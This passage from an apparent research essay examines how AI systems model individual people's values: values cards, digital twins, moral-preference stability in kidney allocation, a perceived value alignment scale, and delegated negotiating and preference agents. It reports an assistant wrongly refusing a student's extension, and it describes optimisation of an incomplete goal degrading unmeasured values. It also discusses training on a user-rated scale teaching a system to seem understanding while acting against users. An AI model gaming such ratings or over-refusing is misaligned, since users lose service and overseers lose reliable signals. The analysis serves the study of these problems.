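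Forer gave everyone the same sketch, but this system chose each card for its similarity to the person's own. The 95% could mean that the matching worked well, or that people readily accept any sympathetic card on the right subject. Showing some people the second or tenth closest match would help separate these explanations.

Klingefjord and colleagues give a reason to expect more resistance to false cards. They argue that people learn what to pay attention to by acting on a value, so it is harder to talk them into claiming one they have never acted on. The moral survey gives this some support, since politically active participants were better at noticing changes on current issues. But participants also argued coherently for views they had rejected minutes earlier, so a detailed explanation doesn't prove that someone has long held the value.

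One published interview shows how a confirmation can conceal a disagreement. A Christian participant received a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed only if the user was Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was only for her and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It then asked whether the card was accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The published interview includes no revised card. If the original wording went into the moral graph, it could support encouraging a Muslim user to follow Islam, which she had refused to endorse.

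The paper also overstates one result. In the main text, 89% is the share of participants who thought their card had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph. In an appendix, the same figure is given as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. But a person can think the ranking is fair and still prefer their own card.

### Endorsement as permission

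Klingefjord and colleagues have a good reply to much of this criticism. They want a model's values to be legitimate, meaning that the people affected recognise and endorse them. For that purpose, a card doesn't have to be an accurate record of what somebody valued before the interview. When a manager signs a letter that her assistant drafted, she makes it her own and the recipient can hold her to it, whether or not she had those thoughts before reading it. A person who confirms a card can likewise authorise others to act on it, even if she had never thought of her values in those terms.

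The historian had the same authority when she took a position on nature, and it makes the reuse of cards less troubling. If someone adopts a card that the system wrote for another person, the card's origin doesn't invalidate her decision, just as people can sincerely sign a petition that a stranger wrote. The 95% is therefore better evidence that people are willing to be represented by the cards than that the system is good at reading people.

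But the participants in the park didn't authorise the reversed answers, because the researchers had deceived them about what they had said. If one of them had learned about the trick and said the new position was better after all, that person would have authorised it. The position would then have been their genuine opinion, though still a false record of their original answer.

The statement also has to be specific enough to limit what others can do with it. One item in Forer's sketch described the reader as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. A user could truthfully approve this, but an assistant could then cite it to justify either accepting or declining a party invitation. Values cards set clearer limits because they list what to pay attention to. But even a specific card isn't enough if the system ignores the limits a person sets on its use. The Christian participant's permission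 covered only conversations with fellow Christians, so using her card with anyone else would go beyond it.

How much a person's approval of a profile matters depends on what the profile is for. If an assistant drafts emails from a profile that its user has read and approved, it matters less whether the profile matches her old questionnaire answers, since she has chosen how she wants to be represented. But her approval can't replace accuracy if she is using the profile to find out what she is like, or if a researcher is using it to predict what she will do.

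### Profiles that make themselves true

An inaccurate profile can also become accurate if the person changes to fit it. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way people change in response to being classified, which can in turn change what the classification describes.

Suppose the historian had accepted the model's rating of 2 for how much she cares about nature. She might stop reading about rivers and start describing herself as a city person. Her chats over the next six months would mention nature even less, and the model would give her another 2, now with better evidence. On a second questionnaire, she might answer 3. The gap would have shrunk from three points to one, and she would probably endorse the new profile. A developer who saw only the later scores could conclude that the model's first profile had been accurate.

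The assistant can also be part of the loop. If it stops suggesting walks and recommends museums because of her low score, she will have more to say about museums. She might still answer 5 on the questionnaire, but her chats would increasingly support the 2. Or the profile might annoy her into signing up for the river clean-up, and the score would then be false partly because she reacted to it.

Changing to fit a description isn't always bad. A participant in the study by Shang and colleagues said their carefully structured style at work was "about how I want to be presented". If a profile helps somebody keep up a style or value they have chosen, changing to fit it serves them. The historian's case would be worse, since she would have given up something she cared about because she believed she had discovered a fact about herself.

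The false feedback experiments support only the first step of this loop, in which people move towards an account they have accepted, and the election studies have conflicting results even on that step. None of these studies followed people through repeated rounds of profiling. To test the whole loop, researchers could show profiles to a random half of a system's users, hide them from the other half, and compare how both groups' answers and behaviour changed over the following months. They would need the second group because some answers change without any feedback.

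## People who disagree with their own earlier answers

People also change their answers without being shown a profile. If the historian had filled in the questionnaire again two weeks later, she might have given care for nature a 4. A model's prediction of 4 would then have been wrong the first time and right the second. A discrepancy between a model and a person is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the person disagrees with herself. Yun and colleagues didn't measure this, but other researchers have, for opinions, personality and decisions about who should get a kidney.

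### Dividing by the person's own consistency

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave a language model the full transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to answer as that person would. Each person and their simulation answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, and the person answered them again two weeks later.

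The simulations chose the person's first answer 68.85% of the time. The people themselves repeated their first answer only 81.25% of the time, which means that the average person changed about 33 of the 177 answers in a fortnight. The second figure is the retest agreement. Park and colleagues divided by it, because a model can hardly be blamed for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat:

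normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, stresses that the 85% figure is normalised and covers only questionnaires and tasks, so it doesn't mean the simulation is right 85% of the time. The simulations gave a different answer from the person on nearly a third of the questions.

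Random guessing would have matched 27.03% of the answers, which comes to 0.33 after the same division. A simulation given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The simulation based on the two-hour interview scored 0.85, about 0.14 higher.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gives her usual answer will match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean 85% of the best possible result. Dividing by a person's consistency can also make a poor simulation look good if the person often changes her answers. A raw accuracy of 60% becomes 0.67 for someone who repeats 90% of her answers,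 but a seemingly perfect 1.0 for someone who repeats 60%.

### Digital twins on new questions

Those simulations used GPT-4o, now an old model, and other researchers couldn't check them against the individual answers because the data weren't public. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions, so that anyone could build digital twins (simulations of particular real people). The first tests gave results similar to the earlier ones, with a raw accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 88%.

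In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news. They gave the twins the same questions and measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its human's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 misses by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or .833. They also calculated, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

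| What the answers drew on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers, with no model | .629 | .001 |
| A model that knew nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| A model with answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .197 |

The twins' accuracy was .748, only slightly higher than the .734 scored by a model with no information about the person. The 500 answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of .197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed from one another less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the uninformed model than to those of the person it was based on.

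Newer models didn't solve the problem in this study. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they got from any set-up was .232.

A 2026 revision of the paper by Park and colleagues, now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used Claude Opus 5.5 and reports more encouraging results. With the interviews alone, accuracy on the General Social Survey was 69.4%, hardly better than in 2024, though the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions. Adding people's survey answers to the interviews helped more. In a check on 200 participants, these better-informed simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64% of the time, so they resembled the person more than they resembled a generic American. The people matched their own earlier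 answers 80% of the time, which gives the simulations a normalised accuracy of about 0.91 (73 divided by 80).

Peng and colleagues set the harder test, because they took the twins' predictions into new subjects, whereas Park and colleagues used survey answers to predict other survey answers. Park's interviewees had also stated the answer to about one question in ten outright, and given a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The 2026 result shows that a simulation can pick up a good deal about an individual, but not that it would do well on a question unlike those it had learned from.

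### Right about the group and wrong about its members

A company that wants to know how many people would buy its product can tolerate a lot of individual errors. Suppose 60 out of 100 people support a policy. A program that picks 60 of the 100 at random and labels them supporters will report the right level of support but be right about only 52 people on average (36 supporters and 16 opponents). A program that labels everybody a supporter will be right about 60 people, even though it overstates support by 40 points.

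With ratings, a simulation can also put people in the right order and still get each person's rating wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from demographics might predict 3 for both. The average is right, but each prediction is off by one point and the two people look the same. Twins built from fuller information might predict 3 and 5. These predictions correctly show who feels less in control, but each is still off by one point, and the average is now too high. The 500 answers seem to have improved the twins in roughly this way, raising the correlation much more than the accuracy.

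Researchers calculate correlations in two ways. One compares different people's answers to the same task, and the other follows a single person's answers across many questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which tests twins built from the same public dataset, reports both. The second can be high even when a twin captures nothing specific to the person, because most people's answers rise and fall on the same questions. According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues calculated theirs the second way, which helps explain why the two teams' correlations were so far apart.

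In the 2026 revision, simulations given only demographic facts produced scores on five broad personality traits that correlated at .73 with people's own. Yet they missed by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, and giving every person the sample's average scores would have done equally well. People's own scores moved by only 0.30 points between the two rounds.

A person represented by a simulation needs it to be accurate about her individually. If it rates the historian's care for nature two points too low and a stranger's two points too high, the errors cancel in a poll's average, but an assistant that books the historian's travel will still use her incorrect score.

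Even the group results were mixed. On average, the twins' answers in the 19 studies differed from people's answers by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that a group average based on ten real people would be about as accurate. Park and colleagues also had people play games in which they divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. In the revised paper, no simulation based on a written description, however detailed, predicted these choices better than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money is at stake.

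Retest agreement also helps when comparing groups. In the revised study, when the simulations were given both interviews and surveys, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher for the best-predicted political group than for the worst-predicted one. People's own two-week consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent political groups. Some of what looks like bias against a group may therefore come from its members changing their answers more often. When the simulations were given only demographic facts, the accuracy gap was 7.9 points, which is harder to explain this way.

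### The same two patients, again and again

Changing an answer on a survey usually has no consequences, but some researchers want to use people's answers to allocate organs. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) turned people's moral judgments about patients into statistical weights for an algorithm that matches kidneys to patients. It was a proof of concept, and the researchers didn't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Projects like this usually survey each person only once.

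In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks, judging 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of the two studies, which included 52 people in the analysis, each of these six pairs appeared twice per session.

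In one recurring pair, Patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose A in 53% of their answers, close to an even split.

For each pair, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each person made their own most common choice. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. On three pairs with an obvious answer, people were at least 99% stable. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time according to the tables, but 10% to 18% according to the abstract. All but five of the 52 people reversed themselves on at least one of the six pairs.

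These departures can't be compared directly with the General Social Survey, where people changed about 19% of their answers, because the two figures count different things. As in the earlier example, someone who is 80% stable will give two matching answers only 68% of the time. Going by the averages and spreads in the table, two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would match roughly 80% of the time. That is close to the survey's retest agreement, although the survey usually offered more than two options.

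Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, a median of eight seconds rather than six. The larger study also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Reversals were more common when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own apparent priorities, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's choices in the study.

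Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while each model in the same-person comparison learned from only one. Even for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so the 79.6% figure probably understates how consistent people are.

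### Noise or a change of mind

Someone who picks patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five gets the same 50% stability score as someone who alternates between them for all ten. The first person may have changed her mind, while the second seems never to have decided. Retest agreement from only two rounds can't distinguish them either. Park and colleagues also scored their simulations against the first round of answers, so they would have marked a simulation wrong for correctly predicting someone's new opinion.

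A single reversal on a hard case is weak evidence of a change of mind. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 really change their view of a case between two sessions, and that everybody departs from their current view by accident 14% of the time. Of the 50 who changed, 43 will give the new answer. But so will 133 of the other 950. Only 43 of these 176 people, or about 24%, have changed their minds. If the same people give the new answer a second time, the share rises to about two thirds, and after a third time it is about 92%. On an easy case, where accidents happen only 1% of the time, a single reversal would already make a real change about 84% likely. (The 5% rate of real change is invented, and the calculation assumes that accidents are independent, which a bad mood lasting all week would upset.)

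*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences repeatedly to learn deeply held views instead of fleeting judgments. This works well against accidental answers. But if a woman switches from preferring A to preferring B halfway through, and the developer simply averages her answers, she will appear indifferent, which she may never have been.

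Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for real changes among 404 people who completed three to five sessions on kidney patients. People reversed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a model to each session to see whether the weight people gave to each detail shifted. Unstable answers and shifting weights often went together, but 49 people had steady answers and shifting weights, while 55 had unstable answers and steady weights.

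The steadiest group tended to rely more and more on the one detail they considered most important. They may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may have got tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but they say no one can tell which it was from the choices alone. Asking people why they changed would help, though people who changed because they were tired can also give good reasons.

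This group also shows why consistency shouldn't be treated as a sign of careful thought. Someone who tries to weigh everything will reverse herself more often than someone who looks only at waiting time, who will give the same answer every time and be very easy to predict. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher in the least steady group than in the steadiest. In three of the four sessions tested, prediction errors for the least steady group also grew with the number of choices between the training data and the prediction. A developer who kept only the people the model predicted well could end up mostly with people who had simplified the problem.

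### The same choice for different reasons

A model can predict a person's choices without representing how the person makes them. For another study of kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people as they chose between patients. In one comparison, one participant chose patient A because A had a dependent who would benefit from the extra ten years. Another thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. A third chose B, who would live longer with the new kidney.

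The first two participants both choose A, so a model that predicts A is right about both. But only the first would lose her main reason for choosing A if A had no dependent, and only the second would if A had joined the list last month. A model that has learned only from their choices may not have seen enough cases to tell which participant has which reason.

Many models in this field add up weighted differences between the patients:

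A's lead over B = weight for dependents × difference in dependents + weight for waiting × difference in years waited + …

If the lead is positive, the model favours A. Keswani and colleagues found several habits that don't fit this formula. One participant thought having any dependents mattered a great deal, but that having two was not much different from having one, since losing a parent is terrible for a child either way. The formula must give a second dependent the same weight as the first. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, whereas the formula gives it the same weight in every comparison.

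A third habit is one that no single set of scores can reproduce. A participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and consider three patients:

- Ann would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Ben would gain 17 years and has one dependent.
- Cal would gain 14 years and has two dependents.

By this rule, Ben beats Ann and Cal beats Ben, because in each pair the years are close and dependents are the deciding factor. But Ann beats Cal, because a six-year difference is not close. A formula that gives each patient a total score can't produce this circle, since Cal would have to score higher than Ben, Ben higher than Ann, and Ann higher than Cal. The participant should get to decide whether to keep her rule. A developer might call it irrational and be glad that the model corrects it, and she might agree after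 seeing the three patients side by side.

The interviews also give the weighted formula some support. When Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding, many participants said assigning weights came closest to what they did, although they couldn't give exact numbers. Models of this general kind can also predict well. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models that combined many decision trees predicted an average of 89% of each person's choices. The reasons people gave in the interviews may also have been partly after-the-fact explanations, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings.

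Still, the difference matters to anyone who has to answer for the decision. A member of a hospital committee who voted for A can explain her vote to B's family. If a model votes on her behalf and gets the right result for different reasons, she has to either defend reasons that aren't hers or make up some that fit. One participant complained that AIs "don't have my thought process". The mismatch also has practical effects once a case is unlike those in the training data, because people with different reasons will then start to disagree.

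Interviews can also show people changing their minds. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a detail was relevant while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Unlike a reversal in a list of choices, this change came with a reason that someone could ask about. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgments, which a model that records only final choices would leave out. Some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

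### When a model keeps an old answer

A model that learns from a single session can turn a hesitant choice into a fixed rule. Suppose a committee member finds patients A and B so close that she would choose A only slightly more often than B, and she happens to choose A on the day of the survey. If the model learns to favour A in such cases, every patient like B will lose, although she would have chosen some of them. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients even if the person deciding is indifferent. The model could instead record that she found the choice close and refer such cases to a human.

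The committee member herself has more reason to complain if she has changed her mind. Suppose in March she puts patients with dependents first. By June she has decided this is unfair to people without children, a concern some of the real participants had. If the hospital's model still favours parents and presents this as her view, it uses her authority to support a position she has given up. Her approval in March doesn't cover this, since people can withdraw permission to speak for them.

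Whether the hospital has wronged her depends on what it could have known and what it let her do. If she told nobody and the hospital asks committee members to review their models every few months, she has been unlucky. If she had no way to correct the model, or the hospital ignored her when she tried, she has a grievance. Her March answers would do her no harm in an archive that dated them and didn't present them as her current views. If she changed her mind on one tired afternoon, she doesn't have much of a complaint either, unless she stands by the change when someone asks again.

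The older answer may represent her better than the newer one, for example if she considered every detail in March and rushed through the questions in June. When the two conflict, the hospital could show her both answers with their dates and ask which one she now stands by and why. This would take a few minutes per case, which is little given how much a kidney matters to either patient.

We don't know how often such reviews would be necessary. The studies by Park and colleagues, Boerstler and colleagues, and Keswani and colleagues each cover about two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Two weeks is long enough to measure how much people waver, but most people probably need longer, or a significant experience, to change what they value. A profile that an assistant uses for five years could go out of date in ways that none of these retests would have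 detected.

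## Assistants that act on a profile, and a scale for how aligned they seem

An assistant can also do the wrong thing with a profile that is up to date. In the example from Hegemann and colleagues, the assistant that wrongly refused a thesis extension had an accurate record of the teacher's past refusals. But refusing ordinary requests doesn't show how much the teacher cares about a student in serious trouble.

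### When an error changes the decision

Suppose the assistant gives consistency and care a weight each, and the two weights add up to 1. Refusing serves consistency and granting serves care, so the assistant does whichever has the larger weight. (This rule and its numbers are only an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

| | Consistency | Care | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First teacher's profile | .60 | .40 | Refuse |
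| First teacher | .45 | .55 | Grant |
| Second teacher's profile | .90 | .10 | Refuse |
| Second teacher | .75 | .25 | Refuse |

Both profiles are wrong by .15 on each value, so they would score the same on a measure of accuracy. But only the first profile's errors reverse the decision.

The second profile is still dangerous, because some emergencies are worse than others. Let the request in the table have a severity of 1, and suppose a graver emergency makes care count for more:

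grant if care weight × severity > consistency weight

The second teacher would grant an extension once severity passed 3 (.75 ÷ .25), but the assistant would refuse until severity passed 9 (.90 ÷ .10). If a student's mother has died and the severity is 5, the assistant refuses, which would horrify the teacher. The first teacher's assistant gets this case right because it errs only when severity is between about 0.8 and 1.5. A developer who tested both assistants on ordinary requests would therefore keep the second teacher's assistant, even though it fails in the worst emergencies.

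An assistant could catch both mistakes if it knew how inaccurate its profile might be. Before sending a refusal, it could check whether moving each weight by .15 would reverse the decision and, if so, ask the teacher. In practice, it would have to estimate the size of the error, and a cautious estimate would lead it to ask more questions.

### When the profile leaves a value out

If the profile gave care no weight, the assistant would refuse no matter how severe the emergency was. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a general version of this problem, in which a person wants more of several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine pursues a goal that includes only some of them.

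Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's goal includes only the first two. Overall value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below 0 (starting amounts and limits chosen here for easy arithmetic).

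| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Goal fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

The system can make things better at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. If it continues, it leaves things worse than they were at the start. Someone who checked it only in the early stages would see only the improvement.

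Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, fully optimising any such incomplete goal will push overall value below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses.

The first condition is that, for any chosen level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. This can happen when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last or requires giving up more to get. The condition fails if gaining a unit of revenue always means giving up exactly one unit of diversity and the two are always worth the same, since the system could then trade one for the other forever with no overall loss.

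The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If diversity and well-being could never drop below 4 in the example, the system would finish with a total of about 19.7, above the 16 it started with.

An assistant that answers a few emails doesn't optimise this hard, so the theorem doesn't predict disaster for the teacher. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives another example where the damage is limited. A traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. The agent can only choose among flights that airlines sell, which limits how bad the result can be. The theorem is more worrying for an assistant that runs someone's finances or calendar for years.

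Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress on a suitably chosen goal is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the list of things a person cares about is long and partly unknown. The second is to update the goal regularly. In the example, the designers would aim for revenue and engagement while these were scarce, then stop once all four amounts reached 5. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result alongside other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises.

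Regular updates also depend on the person noticing what has gone wrong. The teacher could read the assistant's sent emails every Friday, but would have to recognise the refusal as a mistake and work out what the profile was missing.

### A scale built from 1,429 questions

Hegemann and colleagues wanted a standard way to ask users whether a system seems aligned with them. Their Perceived Value Alignment Scale measures how far a person thinks an AI system's values, goals and preferences fit their own, after interacting with it and observing what it does. They built it by collecting items from existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork with AI, and then discarding most of them:

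| Stage | Items left |
| --- | --- |
| Collected from earlier questionnaires | 1,429 |
| Reworded for any AI system, with duplicates and unsuitable items removed | 274 |
| Judged relevant by seven experts | 106 |
| Kept after the first sample of users | 15 |
| Kept after the second sample of users | 13 |

People in the first sample each saw one of six scenarios, which included a household robot, a photo editor and a medical robot that enforced a health plan against a patient's will. They rated all 106 items, and the researchers used factor analysis to look for groups of items that people answered in similar ways. One standard rule suggested eight groups and another suggested six. The researchers kept only two groups, because a plot showed that further groups explained much less of the variation in answers.

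Eight of the 13 final items measure value understanding, which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user (for example, it "can put itself in my shoes"). The other five measure value manifestation, which is whether its actions and results reflect what matters to the user (for example, it "led me away from what I wanted"). Users rate each item from 1 to 5, and the researchers reverse the manifestation scores so that a higher score always means better alignment. The overall score is the average of the two parts. A six-item version, with three items for each part, gives very similar scores.

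The two-part structure fitted the second sample well, with a CFI of .969 (1 is a perfect fit) and an RMSEA of .058 (0 is a perfect fit). People answered the items within each part consistently, with an alpha of .89 for understanding and .91 for manifestation.

But good fit doesn't establish why the items divide into two parts. All eight understanding items are favourable to the system, and all five manifestation items are critical of it. People sometimes answer favourable and critical statements differently whatever the subject, so the division may partly reflect wording. The researchers dropped the only favourable manifestation item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, after it fitted poorly in the second sample. They don't report a test that separates the effects of wording and content. Including both favourable and critical items in each part would help to separate them.

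The paper's participant counts are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 607 people for the first sample and 259 for the second. The text says that 601 people completed the first study and that the researchers removed 88 responses, which would leave 513, but it reports 518. In the second study, 296 people finished and the researchers removed 41, which would leave 255 rather than 259. Gaps of four or five people are unlikely to affect the results, but the abstract's 607 overstates the number of people included in the first factor analysis.

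### A risky turn and the wrong London

Hegemann and colleagues tested whether the scale distinguished better systems from worse ones by showing people contrasting pairs. In one video, a self-driving car waited for oncoming traffic to stop before turning left, and in another it made a risky turn. In the second pair, a user asked a travel agent chatbot for a budget trip to London. One version planned a trip to London, England, while the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

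| Contrast | Value manifestation | Value understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful car over risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| London, England over London, Ontario | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The figures are differences in average score, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw the careful car would give a higher manifestation score than someone who saw the risky one about 72% of the time. For understanding scores, this would happen only about 57% of the time. This gap is some evidence that the two parts measure more than a general reaction to favourable and critical wording.

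These cases are easy, though, because almost anybody would object to a dangerous turn or a trip to the wrong country, whatever their values. The Ontario chatbot disregarded a preference about price, but it also made a mistake about geography. The results show that the scale detects poor performance, but not that it detects a conflict of values between a competent system and a particular user.

A harder test would use two competent cars, one that drives gently and one that saves time within safe limits. Participants would say beforehand how much they care about comfort and speed. If the scale measures alignment with a person's values, people who care more about comfort should score the gentle car higher, and people who care more about speed the fast one. If everyone scored the same car higher, the scale might be measuring general approval.

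Scores on the scale also rose with trust (correlations of .64 for manifestation and .60 for understanding) and fell with how creepy people found the system (−.54 and −.45). Hegemann and colleagues expected these relationships, and a separate check suggested that neither part measured the same thing as trust. Still, someone who generally trusts machines may give an assistant a high score before it has done much to justify it.

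The participants in these studies only watched short videos or read chats. Nobody in the travel study had planned a trip to London, so participants had to imagine wanting what the scenario described when they judged whether the system had led them away from it. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's values or ask what they would have chosen, so the scale can't show whether people who felt understood really were. The persona ratings in the chatbot study had a similar limit, though those participants were judging answers written in their own name.

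### Training a system to score well

Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could test the scale as a training signal. Users could complete the short version after a conversation, and a reward model could learn to predict their answers. Another AI model could instead read the conversation and answer for the user, though nobody yet knows how well its answers would match the user's own.

They warn that this kind of training could teach a system to seem understanding without making it understand anyone better. The scoring makes this fairly easy, because understanding counts for half the score. Suppose a travel agent scores 2 on both parts. If it warmly tells users that it knows money is tight and then books the same expensive hotel, its understanding score might rise to 4, which would raise its overall score from 2 to 3.

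The scale would then be an incomplete goal of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since it omits whatever users can't see. The manifestation items offer some protection, because a user who notices the expensive hotel can mark the system down, but only if the user knows that a cheaper one was available. Hegemann and colleagues recommend adding measures of behaviour that don't depend on users' impressions, and checking whether the scale still works after a system has trained on it.

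### Worse deals that felt fair

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Each person received a $100 budget and described what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes. The models then negotiated with one another without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

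When the same item sold more than once, the stronger model sold it for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, on average. These differences were substantial because the median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of the two mixed markets and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. Random ranking would produce a split at least this favourable to the stronger model about 17% of the time.

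Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That seems right about money, but the fairness ratings are weak evidence for it, because $38 may well be a fair price for a broken bike even though the seller lost the extra $27 that another model could have got. The survey showed people the results of all four markets, so they could have compared prices item by item, but they may not have done so. The volunteers were also judging their employer's product.

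An agent can get more than the price wrong. One employee wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that sold his belongings politely for less might have represented him better. Another employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent got his taste right but overlooked that he had no use for a second one, a mistake that was obvious once he saw the snowboard.

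### Agents that never said "neither"

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent their views on household energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey that included questions on values. The person corrected the description, tried the agent on three scenarios and revised it if its answers seemed wrong.

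People often toned down flattering descriptions. One man replied, when told that he was environmentally responsible, that "whether I really am is another matter". Others noticed when an agent was too decisive. One woman felt evenly divided about letting companies limit people's electricity use in return for discounts, but her agent supported the idea with some safeguards. She objected that it hadn't captured her reluctance.

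Participants accepted other departures and even welcomed some. They liked agents that gave extra reasons for a view they already held. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances, but after reading his agent's answer, he decided that he objected only to control by someone else. The answer may have helped him describe his view better or persuaded him to adopt a new one.

At the end, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell also gave the people and their agents new scenarios separately, and their answers matched much less reliably. The agents gave "strong" answers more often than the people did, and never chose "neither", which people sometimes chose. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour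 and the person against. The agents stressed the benefits to the grid, while people worried about needing the car in an emergency.

Nobody could have seen this pattern by looking only at their own agent. One overly agreeable answer looks like an ordinary mistake, but the same bias across thousands of households could make an unpopular policy look popular. Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine" because people saw their corrections working on a few examples and couldn't tell where the agent would fail next. Their approval was weak evidence that the agent was accurate, as it was when people accepted false profiles as their own.

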